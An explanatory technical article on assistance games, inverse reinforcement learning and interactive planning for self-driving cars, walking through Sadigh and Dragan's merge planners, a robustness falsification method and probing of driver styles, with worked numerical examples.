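# Applying assistance games and learned preferences to self-driving cars among human drivers

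## The assistance game and how a shared road differs from it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work towards one objective, which only the person knows. The machine starts out uncertain about the objective and learns about it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presented the model under the name in its title, which researchers shorten to CIRL. Later papers mostly call it an "assistance game".

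The assistance game is meant to address the problem that objectives written by hand can reward behavior the engineers didn't intend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They include self-driving cars among the machines that need the right objective and the right trade-offs. An objective such as "arrive quickly and hit nothing" doesn't specify how close the car may get to others, how hard it may brake, or whom it should let in.

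Since 2016, researchers have used parts of the model to plan how a self-driving car should merge, cross and yield among human drivers. The model fits this use awkwardly because a car on a public road serves one person but has to deal with many others.

### The 2016 definition

The game has two players, a human and a robot. For present purposes these are a passenger and a car. It consists of

- a set of states of the world, such as the positions and speeds of all vehicles;
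- a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, written θ, and a reward function R(state, human action, robot action; θ) that scores each step;
- a starting distribution over states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

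The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

The reward is often a weighted sum of quantities called features, such as speed, distance to the car ahead, and position in the lane. The reward weights, listed in θ, determine how much each feature counts.

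The important part of the definition is that both players receive the same reward. Both receive more reward if the robot finds out what θ is, so the robot has an incentive to learn and the human has an incentive to teach, without anyone instructing them to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a toy example about office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If only her own turn counted, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. So a person's best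 behaviour can change when a machine is learning from her. They also tested this on a navigation task, using only simulated humans and 500 randomly drawn sets of reward weights. Humans who chose their demonstrations to inform the robot left it with better policies than those who simply collected the most reward.

### Why a belief is all the car needs to remember

Games in which each player holds private information are among the hardest planning problems. Each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and the known methods take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which does not change.

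The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The coordinator is then a single decision-maker who cannot observe θ. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which general methods exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the number of possible hidden states in this POMDP is only the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

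The robot can choose its best next action from the current state and its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ, without the history of the interaction. For example, after a passenger has touched the brake several times in ten minutes, the car might assign probability 0.8 to the passenger wanting a gentle ride and 0.2 to a brisk one. It can then discard its record of the individual touches, because those two probabilities and the surrounding traffic are enough to make the choice.

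The paper acknowledges limits to this result. POMDPs are already hard to solve, and the coordinator has many choices, since each is a rule covering every possible θ. Using a coordinator also requires that the human and robot can agree on their policies before play begins, which the paper calls infeasible in reality.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10^400 possible goals by fixing a model of the human player and searching for the assistant's best policy given that model. Real participants needed fewer actions to build a house with the assistant than alone, though they rated a human expert's help higher. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games repeated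 over many rounds. The guaranteed reward approaches about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would achieve, and under a standard conjecture no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. They leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, which roughly describes a car trip with one passenger.

### Three tools: inference, noise and replanning

Driving researchers have adopted three techniques that are part of the assistance game or related to it. All three work without the full game, which helps explain their popularity.

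Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward weights from their behaviour. Suppose an engineer records someone on a motorway who regularly slows down to stay forty metres behind lorries. The engineer looks for weights under which this driving scores better than the alternatives the driver passed up, and finds that distance must have a large weight relative to speed. Usually many sets of weights fit the same recording, so the engineer needs a further principle for choosing among them.

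How the engineer uses the weights depends on whose they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a robot that infers that a person wants coffee should want the person to have it, not want coffee itself. If the recorded driver is the car's future passenger, the engineer uses the weights to set the car's goals, but if the driver is a stranger in the next lane, the engineer uses them only to predict what that stranger will probably do.

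The method also assumes that the observed person acts as though nobody were learning from them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how this assumption can lead a robot to pursue the wrong goal. In their example, a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. At a certain point, a human who wants the first shape has one correct move, while a human who wants the second can make either that move or another equally good one. Seeing the shared move can at most double the robot's odds on the first shape, because a perfectly rational human who wanted the second would make that move half the time. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the first shape, it ends with at most 2b/(1 + b), so a probability of 0.2 rises to at most 0.33. If b is below one third, the final probability stays below one half, and a human who wants the first shape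 cannot stop the robot from building the second.

A car could have the same difficulty telling a passenger who wants to save fuel from one who wants a smooth ride, since both would ease off the accelerator early. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human considers how it will interpret their moves when choosing them. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough when each goal has its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. These conditions hold only in a special class of games, and the demonstration is a block puzzle worked out by calculation. The approach also relies on a human who wants the robot to understand.

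People do not always take the best action, and a method that assumed they did would break at the first lapse. The usual repair is to treat them as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better-scoring actions more often:

P(action | θ) is proportional to exp(β × R(action; θ))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. The car can also use the formula to infer θ from what the person does. After each observed action, it multiplies its old belief in every θ by the probability of that action under θ, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one.

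Suppose a self-driving car signals that it wants to merge, and the driver beside the gap can brake or hold speed. Suppose also that braking scores one point more than holding speed for a patient driver, and one point less for a hurried driver. With β = 1, the patient driver brakes 73% of the time and the hurried one 27%. If the car starts out considering both types equally likely and sees the driver brake, it raises the probability that the driver is patient to 73%, and a second, similar observation raises it to 88%. With β = 3, the first braking alone would have raised it to 95%. The engineer who chooses β therefore determines how quickly the car becomes confident. In their simulated task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that middling values served the human best. A robot that models human behaviour as pure noise learns nothing from it, while too many reward weights fit the same behaviour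 if the robot assumes the human acts perfectly.

*Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019) models each human driver as a noisily optimal planner, exponentially less likely to choose an action the higher its cost. The car uses drivers' actions to infer what they know as well as what they want, and updates its estimate of its surroundings accordingly. If the car ahead brakes on what looks like an empty road, a hidden pedestrian becomes more probable.

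The third tool is replanning, which control engineers call model predictive control. A merging car plans its steering and acceleration for the next few seconds, carries out the first fraction of a second, measures where the other vehicles are, and plans again. Suppose the first plan assumed that a van in the next lane would slow down, but the van speeds up. The next plan starts from the smaller gap and may have the car merge behind the van instead. Replanning updates the car's estimate of the van's position but not its model of the van's driver, so a car with a poor model will keep predicting that the van will slow down each time it plans.

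### A passenger and many other drivers

None of these tools requires the human and the car to have the same objective, and on a road they often do not. Dragan (2017) writes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, a review of her group's work at Berkeley, that the car shares its passenger's objective, but other drivers are trying to reach their own destinations efficiently, which sometimes conflicts with the car's objective. Other drivers and the car affect each other, but only the passenger is the car's principal, the person whose objective it is meant to serve.

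Dragan therefore starts from a more general game. The human and the robot each have a reward function that depends on both players' actions, and neither necessarily knows the parameters of the other's function. The assistance game is the special case in which the two functions are the same.

When the person and the car have different objectives, the person no longer has a reliable incentive to teach the car what he wants. A passenger benefits when the car infers her preferences correctly, but a driver who wants to keep the car out of his lane may benefit when it overestimates how stubborn he is. His behaviour can therefore mislead the car as well as inform it. Few drivers probably think this through in the second or two they have, but the game no longer discourages them from misleading the car.

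The assistance game's reduction to a single-agent problem also fails on a shared road. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem with a system that coaches people in drone racing. The learner wants a good lap now, but the coach's goal is for the learner to fly well alone. They note that the reduction requires an identical reward for both sides, so their game inherits the difficulty of general games with private information. A merging car and the driver it is trying to merge in front of also have different rewards, so their game is difficult for the same reason.

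Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling people as though they solved the general game. First, computing the solution is intractable. Second, when the rewards differ, the game has many equilibria. At a crossing, for example, "you first" and "me first" may both be stable, and the car could not tell which one the other driver has in mind. Third, even if a computer could solve both problems, people do not make everyday decisions by solving such games.

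### From perfect collaborator to best response

Her group's way round was a sequence of simpler models of the human.

The simplest model of the human is a perfect collaborator, who shares the robot's reward function and follows the best joint plan. The robot computes one plan for both and then carries out its part. A car using this model would plan a merge as if it also controlled the other driver's car. The assumption is plainly false, but replanning makes it usable for some tasks. In an online study with 234 participants, people and a simulated robot divided up a set of targets to visit. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each target the person reached than when it kept to the original plan. A version that also inferred the person's next target did better still. However, the task was designed to give both sides the same objective, so the result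 is weak evidence about traffic.

The next model keeps the shared reward but drops the assumption that the human acts perfectly. The human is now a short-sighted collaborator who picks whatever looks best at the moment. In Dragan's example, a robot hands someone a mug. People take it in whatever way is comfortable, even if they must then twist an arm to put it on the shelf. A robot that predicts this can hold the mug so that the comfortable grip also works for placing it on the shelf. The robot now chooses its action based on how it predicts the person will respond, instead of planning as if it controlled the person.

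The third model extends that idea to a human who is a non-collaborator with a different reward function from the car's. He best-responds, meaning that he takes the car's plan as fixed and does whatever is best for himself given that plan. For each plan it might follow, the car predicts the driver's best response, and then it picks the plan that scores highest for itself given that response. The driver does not try to influence the car in return, which avoids an endless regress of each side reasoning about the other. Dragan and her co-workers used this model in the leader-follower planner they built in 2016.

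A car that expects other drivers to react to it can start merging on a busy motorway when the driver behind has room to slow down. If it treated them as moving obstacles and only kept clear of their predicted paths, it might never find a gap.

The model makes the strong assumption that the other driver has access to the car's planned trajectory, which no real driver has. With replanning, the driver is modeled as responding to several seconds of the plan, even though the car will carry out only the first step. The model also assumes that the car knows the other driver's reward function, which in practice engineers learn beforehand by inverse reinforcement learning. Dragan herself calls the assumption of perfect information in these models disappointing. Some drivers are aggressive and some are not paying attention, so her group later added a belief over the driver's reward parameters, which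 the car updates with the noisily rational formula as it drives.

### What driving research borrows

Most work on self-driving cars among human drivers uses parts of the assistance game without solving it. These parts include a reward function learned from people, a belief about what a particular person wants, and a human who acts for reasons and reacts to the machine. The work leaves out the joint solution, in which human and machine each choose their policy knowing that the other is doing the same.

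A fixed model of the human usually takes the place of the joint solution. If a formula gives the other driver's action in every situation, then he is mathematically part of the environment, like the friction of the road. The car faces a single-agent problem again, even without a shared reward. Wang and colleagues use a fixed model in their coaching system after observing that they can't use the proper reduction. Laidlaw and colleagues use one even where the rewards do coincide, because it makes the computation manageable.

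The predictions then depend entirely on the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of their Minecraft players and found that those built purely on reward maximisation predicted people badly. For people building alone, the two reward-based models had prediction errors of about 12.2 and 6.9, while the best model trained to imitate recorded players had an error of 1.9. Minecraft is very different from motorway driving, and the reward-based models pursued a goal set by the experimenters, whereas driving researchers usually fit the weights to recorded drivers. Still, the result is a warning for a field whose planners often predict people by calculating what would maximise their reward.

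The best-response model takes the car's own reward as given, which tends to overlook the passenger. Dragan argues that a machine meant to help someone should treat its own objective as uncertain too, and learn it from that person, for instance by asking which of two short drives they prefer. Learning what the passenger wants uses much the same mathematics as predicting what other drivers will do, but only learning what the passenger wants is assistance.

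### The assumptions of the ideal model

An assistance game that a machine could solve and then play well with a real person would need seven things to hold.

1. One human. The game has a single human player, who is also the principal. A road has a passenger and any number of other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version in which the robot would serve a group of people with competing aims, but only as an idea for later work.

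2. A shared reward. Car and human receive the same reward at every step. This is plausible for the passenger, at least as a design goal, and generally false for other drivers.

3. A fixed reward that the human knows. A passenger may begin a trip relaxed and end it late for a train, or may not know how much hard braking she will tolerate until she feels it. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preference change from round to round, provided that the changes do not depend on how the interaction has gone. A driver who grows impatient because the car keeps hesitating violates that condition.

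4. A correct model of how the human acts. The car can learn from an action only if it knows how probable that action was under each possible reward. A missing feature or a badly chosen β can leave it confident and wrong.

5. A human who knows the car is learning. Teaching depends on this. Dragan compares it to a gymnastics coach, who does not demonstrate a move the way she would perform it at the Olympics. An other driver may not realise that the car beside him is automated, let alone that it is drawing conclusions from his braking.

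6. A full view of the state. In the 2016 definition θ is the only thing the robot cannot see. On a road, parked lorries and limited sensors hide vehicles and pedestrians. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) adds that even where sensors measure the physical state of other vehicles well, the car can infer their drivers' intentions and aggressiveness only indirectly.

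7. A solvable problem. The car has to find its answer while the traffic moves, with continuous positions and speeds and often several vehicles at once. Dragan reports that real-time planning gets harder as the models of people become more complex, and that planners can get stuck on a plan that beats its near neighbours but is poor overall.

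## A car that plans on how other drivers will react

The best-response model, in which the other driver takes the car's plan as fixed and does what is best for himself, comes from a planner for simulated cars. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) started from the observation that a self-driving car's actions affect what the drivers around it do. In her Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) gives the method in full and then searches for small errors in the driver model that would lead to a collision.

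### Why the obstacle model keeps waiting

The usual planner predicts where each nearby vehicle will go and looks for a path that stays clear of all of them. Sadigh lists three common assumptions behind the prediction: other vehicles will keep their present speed, they will roughly follow one of a set of known paths, or they may do anything within fixed limits. Under each, the prediction does not depend on what the car itself does, so the planner treats other drivers as moving obstacles. In a later article, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, she describes this as the common assumption in the industry.

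Suppose a car needs to change lanes in front of a driver who is so close that he would have to brake. If the car merges, he loses 2 points for delay and discomfort by braking, or 10 by holding his speed, because he would nearly hit the car. The car gains 5 points if it merges and he brakes, loses 20 if it merges and he doesn't, and gets 0 for waiting. A planner that predicts he will hold his speed values the merge at −20, so the car waits. The car also waits if its planner allows for anything he might do within fixed limits, because those limits include holding his speed.

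Replanning does not help, because a moment later the same driver is still holding his speed, and once he has passed, another takes his place. While traffic stays dense, the car compares −20 with 0 each time and waits again. Dragan gives this as the reason such cars never get to merge on a highway and get stuck at four-way stops. The car also collects no evidence against its prediction, since it never makes the move that would cause someone to brake.

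The obstacle planner fails to merge only while there are no natural gaps. In lighter traffic it merges, but later. In a poster about the 2016 work, Sadigh and colleagues show it merging behind the human driver, while their own planner merges ahead of him, predicting that he will brake. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, an extended version of the same research, Sadigh, Landolfi, Sastry and colleagues (2018) grant that treating drivers as obstacles is physically safe, but object that it makes the car defensive and hard for others to read. They report that a car using the response model drives more efficiently.

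### Three simplifications

Sadigh begins with the general game, in which the car and the driver each maximise their own reward without knowing the other's. She assumes that both can see all positions and speeds, and that the vehicles respond fully predictably to steering and pedals, which she considers reasonable for a short encounter. Even with these assumptions, no known method solves the game when positions and speeds are continuous, so she simplifies it in three ways.

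Engineers estimate human drivers' reward weights from recorded driving before the car goes on the road. The car then uses those weights as if they were correct for every driver it meets.

She also shortens the horizon, so the car replans over a fixed number of time steps instead of planning to the end of the encounter. This keeps the computation manageable and suits sensors with limited range, but the car cannot account for anything that happens after the last step of its plan.

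Sadigh's remaining simplification concerns the driver. She first supposes that he guesses the rest of the car's plan from what the car has done so far and chooses his best response to that guess. She then assumes his guess is correct, reasoning that a driver can extrapolate well over such a short time. She says this model would certainly not work well against an adversary, but she hypothesizes that it works well enough in everyday driving.

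### The two nested optimisations

In the simplified problem, x stands for the current positions and speeds, u_R for the car's plan and u_H for the driver's. Each plan is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands. R_R and R_H are the rewards that the car and the driver collect over the planning horizon.

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

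The first line gives the driver's best response to a given plan of the car. The second line gives the car's best plan, and it contains the first because the car must work out the driver's response to a plan before scoring it. Control engineers call such a system underactuated, because the car controls its own wheels directly but controls the other vehicle only indirectly, through the driver's reaction.

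In the merge example, the inner optimisation compares a penalty of 2 with a penalty of 10 and predicts that the driver will brake. The outer optimisation compares +5 with 0, so the car merges. The obstacle planner has the same reward and view of the road, and differs only in its prediction.

Now suppose that the driver is noisily rational and brakes with probability p. The merge is then worth 5p − 20(1 − p), or 25p − 20, which is positive only if p is above 80%. Braking is 8 points better for him than holding speed, so

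p = 1 / (1 + exp(−8β))

and p exceeds 80% when the rationality coefficient β is above about 0.17. At β = 0.5 he brakes 98% of the time and the merge is worth about 4.6 points, nearly as much as with a perfectly rational driver. At β = 0.1 he brakes only 69% of the time, and merging loses the car almost 3 points on average.

Sadigh's planner skips this calculation and treats the driver's most probable action as certain, so it would merge whether β was 0.1 or 0.5. She uses the noisily rational formula only to learn the reward weights, and she calls planning with probabilities an important next step.

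### Getting the gradient through the driver's response

The planner has to solve the driver's optimisation again for every plan it evaluates for the car. To avoid trying a great many plans, it starts from one and improves it in small steps, using the gradient to find the direction of change that raises the car's reward fastest.

A change of plan affects the car's reward directly, and it also affects it by changing what the driver does:

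total effect = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first two of these three terms are easy to compute because R_R is a known formula that software can differentiate. The last term, which measures how the driver's best response changes with the car's plan, is difficult because the response has no formula and can only be found by solving an optimisation problem.

Sadigh gets round this with implicit differentiation. At his best response, the driver cannot gain by braking slightly more or slightly less, so the slope of his reward with respect to his own action is zero. If the car changes its plan a little, he adjusts, and at the new best response the slope is zero again. Differentiating that condition gives

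∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the car pushes a distance m into the lane, the driver brakes with strength b, and his reward is −b² − (b − m)². The first term represents the discomfort of braking, and the second penalises braking too little or too much for the size of the intrusion. The slope of the reward with respect to b is −4b + 2m, which is zero at b = m/2, so the driver brakes half a unit harder for each extra unit of intrusion. The second derivative with respect to b is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula also gives −(2/−4), or one half, without first solving for b.

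The planner passes the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that needs fewer steps because it estimates the curvature as it goes. Sadigh describes the resulting speed as close to real time. In later driving simulations, *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that planning with this nested model took roughly four times as long as planning around a naive, fixed prediction.

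The search is also local, meaning that it improves the plan it starts from. The derivative describes how one particular response shifts, such as a driver braking a little harder, but not whether the driver would stop braking and swerve into the next lane instead. If the best plan depends on such a switch, the planner will find that plan only if it starts close to it.

### A reward learned from one driver

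The nested optimisation is only as good as R_H, the driver's reward. Sadigh builds it as a weighted sum of five features:

- distance to the edges of the road, through a term that grows steeply near the edge;
- distance to the middle of the lane, through a term of the same shape;
- speed, as the squared difference from the speed limit;
- heading, measured against the direction of the road;
- closeness to the other car, as a bell-shaped hump stretched along that car's heading, so that being two metres behind it counts for more than being two metres to its side.

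She recorded driving in a simulator and looked for the weights that made the recordings most probable, assuming a noisily rational driver. Her fitting method requires only that each recorded manoeuvre score better than similar ones, not that it be the best possible.

All the recordings came from a single driver, who shared the simulated road with several automated cars on precomputed routes. The weights therefore describe one person, but the planner applies them to everyone. Because the automated cars couldn't respond to the driver, he had nothing to gain by trying to influence them. His driving was bound to look like that of someone who takes the other cars' plans as fixed, and the recordings can't show whether he would have tried to influence cars that did respond.

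None of the five features accounts for indicators, horns or whose turn it is at a junction. Sadigh argues that the model was still enough for the planner to produce behaviour that people could interpret and that affected them as intended.

### Slowing a driver, moving him over, letting him go first

Sadigh compared two reward functions for the car to test whether the planner could bring about a chosen effect. The control version resembled the learned human reward, so the car tried to travel fast and avoid collisions. The experimental version added a term that rewarded the car when the other driver acted in a chosen way. No passenger would ask for most of these effects, but they make it easy to measure whether the car has any influence. In the simulated runs, the other driver behaved exactly as the model predicted.

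In one scenario, the self-driving car and a human driver start in separate lanes of a highway. The car's reward has an added term, the negative square of the human's speed, so the reward is higher the slower he drives. Under the control reward alone, he drives on undisturbed, but adding the term makes the car move in front of him, because its planner predicts that he will then brake.

In another scenario, the self-driving car starts ahead of the human driver in the same lane. The added term rewards the car when the human moves left or, in a second version, right. The car straddles two lanes, leaving the human only the third.

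In the last scenario, the car is at an intersection and gets more reward if the human crosses first. The planner makes it back up slightly only because this makes crossing safer for the human, which raises his predicted reward for crossing. A person watching would probably take the movement as a polite signal, but Sadigh programmed no signals, and the planner contains no model of communication.

The car can behave similarly even when its objective has no term for influencing other drivers. Sadigh and colleagues report that it also merges in front of a human when this gets it to its own goal faster. This is the useful case for a passenger, and it is the one in the merge example.

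### Ten people at the wheel

Testing with a simulated driver who follows the model exactly cannot establish that the model is right, so Sadigh recruited ten people, eight men and two women, all with a driving licence and at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that displayed the road from above, and they encountered both the car with the control reward and the car with the added term. Sadigh measured the driving behaviour that the car was trying to change.

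| What the car tried to do | What people did | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Squared speed was lower than with the control car | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | They moved further to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001; p < 0.0001 for left and p < 0.001 for right |
| Let the driver cross first | More of them crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

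All three effects went in the intended direction and are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the large numbers in the tests come from repeated drives by the same ten people, so they are weak evidence of how much drivers in general differ.

Sadigh also plotted what a driver who matched the model perfectly would have done in the two highway scenarios. In the first, participants slowed down when the car merged in front of them, whereas with the control car they kept speeding up, but they did not follow the predicted curve. She attributes the difference to people not acting exactly as the model predicts.

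A much cruder model could have predicted the direction of these effects, because almost anyone brakes when a car cuts in, and almost anyone faced with two blocked lanes takes the third. But a merging car needs to know how soon and how hard the driver will brake, and the learned reward was less accurate at predicting that.

The study also did not compare the two kinds of prediction. Dragan summarises it as a comparison with a car that treats people as obstacles, but the conditions in Sadigh's account differ in the car's reward. The results show that a planner with the response model can produce an effect the engineer specifies, but not how the same participants would have reacted to an obstacle planner with the same goal. Later studies examined whether people keep reacting the same way after meeting such a car many times.

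Sadigh considers the restriction to a single human driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator. She writes that it is not immediately clear how to formulate the problem when several drivers all react to one another.

### The driver cannot see the plan

The merge example shows how much can depend on the assumption that the driver knows the car's plan.

The driver compared a cost of 2 with a cost of 10 because he was certain that the car would merge. If he instead thinks it will merge with probability q, braking still costs him 2, but holding speed costs him 10 if the car merges and nothing if it stays in its lane, for an expected cost of 10q. Braking is then better only if q is above 20%. If the car has merely drifted towards the line, a perfectly rational driver may think a merge is less likely than that and hold his speed. The car still predicts that he will brake, because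 it assumes he knows its plan.

Merging can be a mistake even when q is high enough that braking is the other driver's better option. At q = 30%, braking is only one point better for him than holding speed. If he is noisily rational with β = 0.5, he brakes 62% of the time, and merging is worth about −4.4 points. A car that used the noisy formula but believed he knew the plan would expect him to brake 98% of the time and would value merging at about +4.6 points.

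Replanning gives some protection, because once the car starts to move over, the driver has more reason to expect a merge, and the car can see whether he is slowing down before it commits itself. But the planner gives the car no reason to signal its intention, either by moving early or by using an indicator, because the driver in the model already knows it. When the car does something that looks communicative, such as backing up at an intersection, the predicted effect comes entirely from the change in the vehicles' positions.

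### Searching for a driver who would crash

Even a driver who could see the car's whole plan might not respond as the car expects, because the learned reward may be slightly wrong. Sadigh gives several reasons. The engineers may have left out a feature that matters to people, a weighted sum may be the wrong kind of formula, or there may be too few recordings. The recordings also come from different drivers than the one the car meets.

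In her example, a car changes lanes because the model predicts that a nearby driver will keep to a certain path. The driver takes a slightly different path, and the two vehicles end up too close to be safe. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia published this part of the thesis separately as *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (2019). They wanted to know how large the error in the reward has to be before such a case becomes possible. They call their method falsification because they search for a counterexample to the claim that the car is safe.

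They assume that the driver's true reward, which is unknown, differs from the learned one by less than some number δ for all starting positions and actions of the two vehicles. They then look for the driver behaviour that is worst for the car, considering only behaviour that is the driver's best response under at least one reward within δ of the learned one.

Sadigh and her co-authors prove that this does not require searching through every possible reward function. A driver's action qualifies exactly when the learned reward scores it within 2δ of the best action. The true reward can be up to δ higher than the learned one for the dangerous action and up to δ lower for the predicted action, so their ranking can reverse only if the gap between their learned scores is smaller than 2δ. Conversely, whenever the gap is that small, adding δ to the learned reward for the dangerous action and subtracting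 δ for all the others gives a reward under which the dangerous action is best.

In the merge example, the gap between braking and holding speed is 8 points, so an error of just over 4 would be enough for a rational driver to hold his speed. That is a large error, given that he loses 10 points in the worst outcome. With real steering and braking, the choices are continuous. A driver's reward changes very little near his best path, so he can move some distance from it while losing almost nothing. Small errors therefore become dangerous when the two vehicles are only that distance apart.

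The theorem turns the search into an ordinary optimisation with one constraint, which took a quarter of a second on average on a laptop-class processor. The optimisation needs only the car's plan and the learned reward, so engineers could use it on a car that plans differently, such as with a neural network. Sadigh and colleagues applied it to two simulated manoeuvres. The figures are in the units of the learned reward.

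| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward exactly right | No collision | No collision |
| Error at which they show a riskier pass | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Error at which they show a collision | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Threshold at which collisions begin | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Sadigh and colleagues' theorem shows that *some* reward function at each threshold distance from the learned one leads to a collision. They claim more than this when they write that the lane change becomes unsafe for any model of the human at least 0.11 from the learned one. Many reward functions at that distance would not lead to a collision, including that of a driver who is more cautious than the model.

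The authors also suspect that the solver sometimes got stuck on a solution that was not the worst, because the car's worst-case reward at the intersection did not fall smoothly as the permitted error grew. If so, a collision may be possible with an error smaller than 0.025. However, the formal problem holds the car's plan fixed while the driver deviates from the prediction. A car that replanned every fraction of a second might brake or swerve in time.

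### How wrong the learned reward is

Using the thresholds requires an estimate of δ for real people. To estimate it, Sadigh and colleagues show a person two driving trajectories and ask which they prefer. Suppose the learned reward scores trajectory B higher than A by 0.2, but the person prefers A. Then the error in B's score (learned minus true) minus the error in A's must be more than 0.2. If the person prefers B, this difference must be less than 0.2. Each answer thus gives a lower or upper bound on the difference between the errors.

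The method sorts the answers by those values and estimates, for each value, the probability that the difference in errors lies below it. These probabilities can't fall as the values rise. Suppose four answers, in order, are "above, below, above, below". Taken one at a time, they give probabilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, but the third can't be lower than the second. The best-fitting estimate pools the middle two answers and gives 0, ½, ½ and 1. A simple geometric construction provably finds the right pools for any number of answers, in little more time than it takes to sort them.

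From 100 such questions, they chose an error bound of 0.1. The planner passes the lane change under that bound, because collisions begin only at an error of 0.11. It fails at the intersection, where an error of 0.025 is enough to cause a collision.

It is less clear how far the bound can be trusted. The paper gives it a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", although it has just defined ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence. Even if the confidence is 74%, the more favorable reading, about a quarter of comparisons between trajectories would fall outside the bound, while the theorem requires it to hold for all of them.

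The estimate also assumes that people answer without mistakes and that errors are independent across trajectories and symmetric around zero. Sadigh and her co-authors add that people's preferences between two trajectories may differ from how they actually drive, but consider the preferences a reasonable stand-in for this purpose. A stricter confidence level would require a larger bound, and the lane change has a margin of only 0.01.

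## A car that tests a driver to learn their driving style

The leader-follower planner uses the same reward weights for every driver the car meets. Sadigh expects this to cause problems, because some drivers are more defensive than the learned model and others would not brake for a merging car at all. The same person also drives differently when looking at a phone. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore let the car estimate a driver's style during the encounter. In what they call active information gathering, the car also plans small manoeuvres, or probes, to prompt a reaction that reveals the style.

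### Why one model of all drivers fails

In the merge example, the car gains 5 points if it merges and the driver brakes, loses 20 if it merges and he doesn't, and gets 0 if it waits. Suppose half of all drivers are attentive and brake with probability 0.9, while the other half are distracted and brake with probability 0.2. Merging is worth an average of 2.5 points in front of an attentive driver and −15 in front of a distracted one.

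If an engineer fits one model to both groups, it predicts that any driver will brake 55% of the time. Merging then has an expected value of −6.25 points, so the car always waits. If the engineer fits the model only to attentive drivers, the car also merges in front of people looking at their phones. A car that could tell the two groups apart would merge half the time and average 1.25 points per encounter.

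Sadigh's car keeps a belief over a driver's possible reward weights. Covering every combination of weights would take too much computation, so the car considers only a few driving styles, each with its own weights, and assumes that a driver keeps the same style throughout the encounter. Dragan describes the styles as clusters of users, but the experiments used only two, which Sadigh set by hand. She started with the generic reward learned in the simulator and gave the attentive driver a high weight on avoiding collisions and the distracted driver a lower one. Her distracted driver therefore cares less about avoiding collisions, whereas a real one has usually just not seen the car. More detailed models of attention are meant to capture this difference.

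### What one nudge reveals

After each reaction, the car uses the noisily rational formula to update its belief about the driver's style. How likely the driver is to brake depends on both their style and what the car does, so the car can learn more from reactions to some actions than to others.

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to both styles and nudges towards the driver's lane. With the braking probabilities above, it should assign a probability of 0.55 to him braking. If he brakes, the probability that he is attentive rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If he doesn't, it falls to 0.05/0.45, or 11%.

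The planner measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the belief b, where b(θ) is the probability of style θ:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

Two equally likely styles have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The entropy falls to 0.68 bits if the driver brakes and 0.50 bits if the driver doesn't. The average, weighted by how likely each reaction is, is 0.60 bits, so the nudge has an expected information gain of about 0.4 bits.

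If the car only stays in its lane and watches, neither type of driver has a reason to brake, and both hold their speed with probability 0.95. The car multiplies its belief in each type by the same number, so rescaling returns both beliefs to 50%. Watching for longer doesn't help the car tell the two types apart while they behave alike.

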